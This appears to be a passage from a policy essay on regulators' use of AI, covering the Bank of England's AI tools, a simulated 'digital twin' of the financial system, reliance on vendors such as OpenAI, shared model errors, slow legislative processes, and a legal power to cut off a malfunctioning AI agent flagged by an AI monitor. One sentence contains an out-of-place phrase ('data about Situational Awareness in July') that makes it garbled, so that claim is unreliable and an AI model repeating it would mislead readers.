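The Bank of England is among the authorities that have started using AI. In April, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was using it to analyse larger datasets, which could help it forecast economic growth and spot banks heading for trouble. The Bank had also given staff AI assistants for summaries, notes and code. Its supervisors were exploring language models to extract data from documents and answer questions asked in ordinary English. Breeden said the assistants had made staff more productive but gave no figures. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of authorities found the value of AI hard to measure.

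By June, Breeden was more ambitious and said that AI should transform how central banks do their job. AI agents could combine many kinds of data and work out how current conditions might go wrong. They might do this with a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulated copy in which the Bank could watch banks, funds and other participants react to one another. The Bank's experiments with AI traders in a simulated market are a small step toward this.

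Unlike a stress test of individual banks, a digital twin could estimate which other funds would receive margin calls if a large fund had to sell its shares, and which banks had lent to them. But it would need data on who had borrowed from whom, and regulators lacked that data about Situational Awareness in July. A simulation built from incomplete records could produce very precise estimates that left out the most dangerous loans.

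The Bank could check the simulation more easily if it used it to predict smaller events as well as to warn of crises. Each week, the simulation could predict which kinds of fund would sell after a 3% fall in share prices, and the Bank could compare those predictions with actual trades. This would give Bank staff some of the regular feedback that hurricane forecasters get, although a simulation that works well for small falls might still fail in a crash.

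### Relying on the companies that officials oversee

Most authorities that use modern AI have to get it from outside companies. In the Cambridge survey, 65% of authorities had built tools on these companies' models, and 48% used OpenAI's. A supervisor that reorganises its work around such a model can lose access to it overnight, as European defenders did in June 2026. The company might also learn what officials are investigating from the questions they ask the model.

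A banking supervisor that uses an AI company's model to read banks' documents faces only a mild conflict of interest, because the company has little stake in what the supervisor finds. The conflict would be much more serious if the European Commission or an AI security institute used, for example, OpenAI's model to assess OpenAI's safety records, because OpenAI would have built the main tool used to examine it.

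Shared mistakes are a danger even when everyone is honest. Suppose a bank's AI and its supervisor's AI each miss 10% of the faulty loans they check. Only 1% of the faulty loans get past both if the two models make unrelated mistakes, but nearly 10% could if the bank and the supervisor use the same model in the same way. Such overlap is probably common already, since 76% of the surveyed firms use OpenAI's models.

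Supervisors can reduce all these risks by using a model that the firms they check don't use and by keeping an open model on their own computers as a fallback. An open model would be somewhat less capable, but nobody could withdraw it. Supervisors also need staff who can still do the work without AI. Traditional financial institutions seem more alert than their supervisors to the danger of losing that ability. Among these institutions, 60% counted the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" among the main risks, compared with 42% of authorities.

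The objection is weakest when officials can check the work independently. A supervisor can run a proof checker without trusting Claude or Anthropic, and a forecaster can compare the predictions of DeepMind's model with the actual storm. The objection applies most to advice on matters of judgment, where officials may be unable to tell an honest mistake from a slanted answer.

### Votes, courts and treaties

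Faster analysis shortens only part of an institution's response. Suppose a new rule takes 24 months, with 8 spent on research and drafting and 16 on consultation, a vote and giving firms time to comply. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times faster, the whole process still takes 16.8 months, or 30% less. At the four-month doubling rate that Breeden cited, the length of task AI can complete would grow 18-fold in that time instead of 64-fold, so officials would be closer to keeping pace but still well behind.

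AI can also speed up parts of the other 16 months. It can sort thousands of consultation responses or translate a draft treaty in minutes, but lobbyists can use it to send more responses. Some of the delay also has a purpose. A consultation gives people time to discover that a rule would harm them, and a court has to hear both sides. Governments talked about autonomous weapons for 13 years mainly because powerful countries did not want binding rules, and better analysis would not have changed that.

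This objection seriously weakens the claim that AI can close the lag for problems that need a new law or treaty, and the case for pacing remains strongest for those problems. The objection is weaker where AI provides an earlier warning. If a three-day hurricane forecast is as reliable as a two-day one used to be, a city can start evacuating a day sooner, although the evacuation takes just as long. A central bank that spotted dangerous borrowing six months earlier would also gain time, even if its committees met no more often.

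Legislators can also make slow decisions in advance, as exchanges do when they set the price fall that halts trading. A law could let a supervisor cut off a malfunctioning AI agent's access to payments for 48 hours, subject to later court review. An AI monitor could then raise the alarm within seconds, and an official could confirm it and act within minutes. The monitor could raise false alarms just as quickly, so the official should have a second source of evidence to check.
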